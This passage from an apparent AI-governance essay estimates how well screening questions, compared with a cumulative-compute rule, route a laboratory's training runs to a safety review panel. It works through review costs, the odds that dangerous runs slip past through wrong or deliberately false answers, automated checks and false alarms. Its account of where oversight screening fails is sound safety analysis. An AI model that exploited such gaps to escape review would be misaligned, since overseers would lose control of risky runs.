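The eight runs give each kind of experiment equal weight, but a real laboratory runs far more small tests and routine fine-tunes than anything else. Suppose a laboratory plans 100 runs like B, 50 like H and one like each of the other six, 156 in all. The cumulative rule would send 55 of these plans to the panel, 51 of them needlessly, while the questions would send six. If a full review takes five people a day each, the panel would spend 275 working days on reviews under the cumulative rule and 30 with the questions. Filling in 156 forms at ten minutes each would add 26 hours of researchers' time.

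That saving depends on researchers answering correctly. Run A would go to the panel regardless of the answers on its form, but C, D, E and F would go only if their forms were filled in correctly. If one in ten forms for dangerous runs contains a wrong answer that keeps the run from the panel, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one of the four won't be reviewed. Some wrong answers would be deliberate, since a researcher with a deadline has a reason to answer "no", but many would be honest mistakes, because people often believe that a sandbox is closed when it isn't.

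The laboratory can collect some answers automatically instead of asking the researcher. The software that starts a run can record which base model the run uses, which network addresses it can reach and whether the usual filters are on. Questions that ask for specific facts are also harder to answer out of habit. "List every outside system the model can contact" requires more thought than "Is the sandbox secure?", and a reviewer can check the answer.

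Subject matter is harder to check automatically and often requires judgement. For example, a fine-tune meant to teach formatting might train on reports about security flaws. A strict reviewer would call that hacking data, while a lenient one would say the model learns only where to put the headings. The laboratory should write down how it decides such cases, so that two teams with the same plan get the same answer. It also has to decide what makes a base model dangerous. That requires evaluating the model with a realistic token budget, and evaluating it again when what counts as realistic changes.

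The laboratory could also use cumulative compute to choose which forms a colleague checks, without sending anything to the panel. The colleague would check the form for every run on a strong base model that the questions would otherwise send to the log. In the example, checking 50 forms like H's would take about 12 hours at 15 minutes each. If the check caught half of the mistakes on C, D and F, the chance of at least one dangerous run getting through would fall from 34 to 23 per cent. The check would not cover E, which has no strong base model, so somebody would also need to check some of the specialised runs. The colleague would also see the plan for the ninth run, and might ask whether anyone had tested the sandbox or tried the tasks.

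If the laboratory adds a question after every incident, it will also add false alarms, because one worrying answer can be enough to trigger a review. If each of ten questions wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless plans, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would flag 18 per cent. The panel would then have to review about 27 of the 150 small tests and routine fine-tunes. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators check at least every couple of months whether a compute threshold needs updating. The laboratory could review its questions as often, and remove or reword those that have produced only false alarms.
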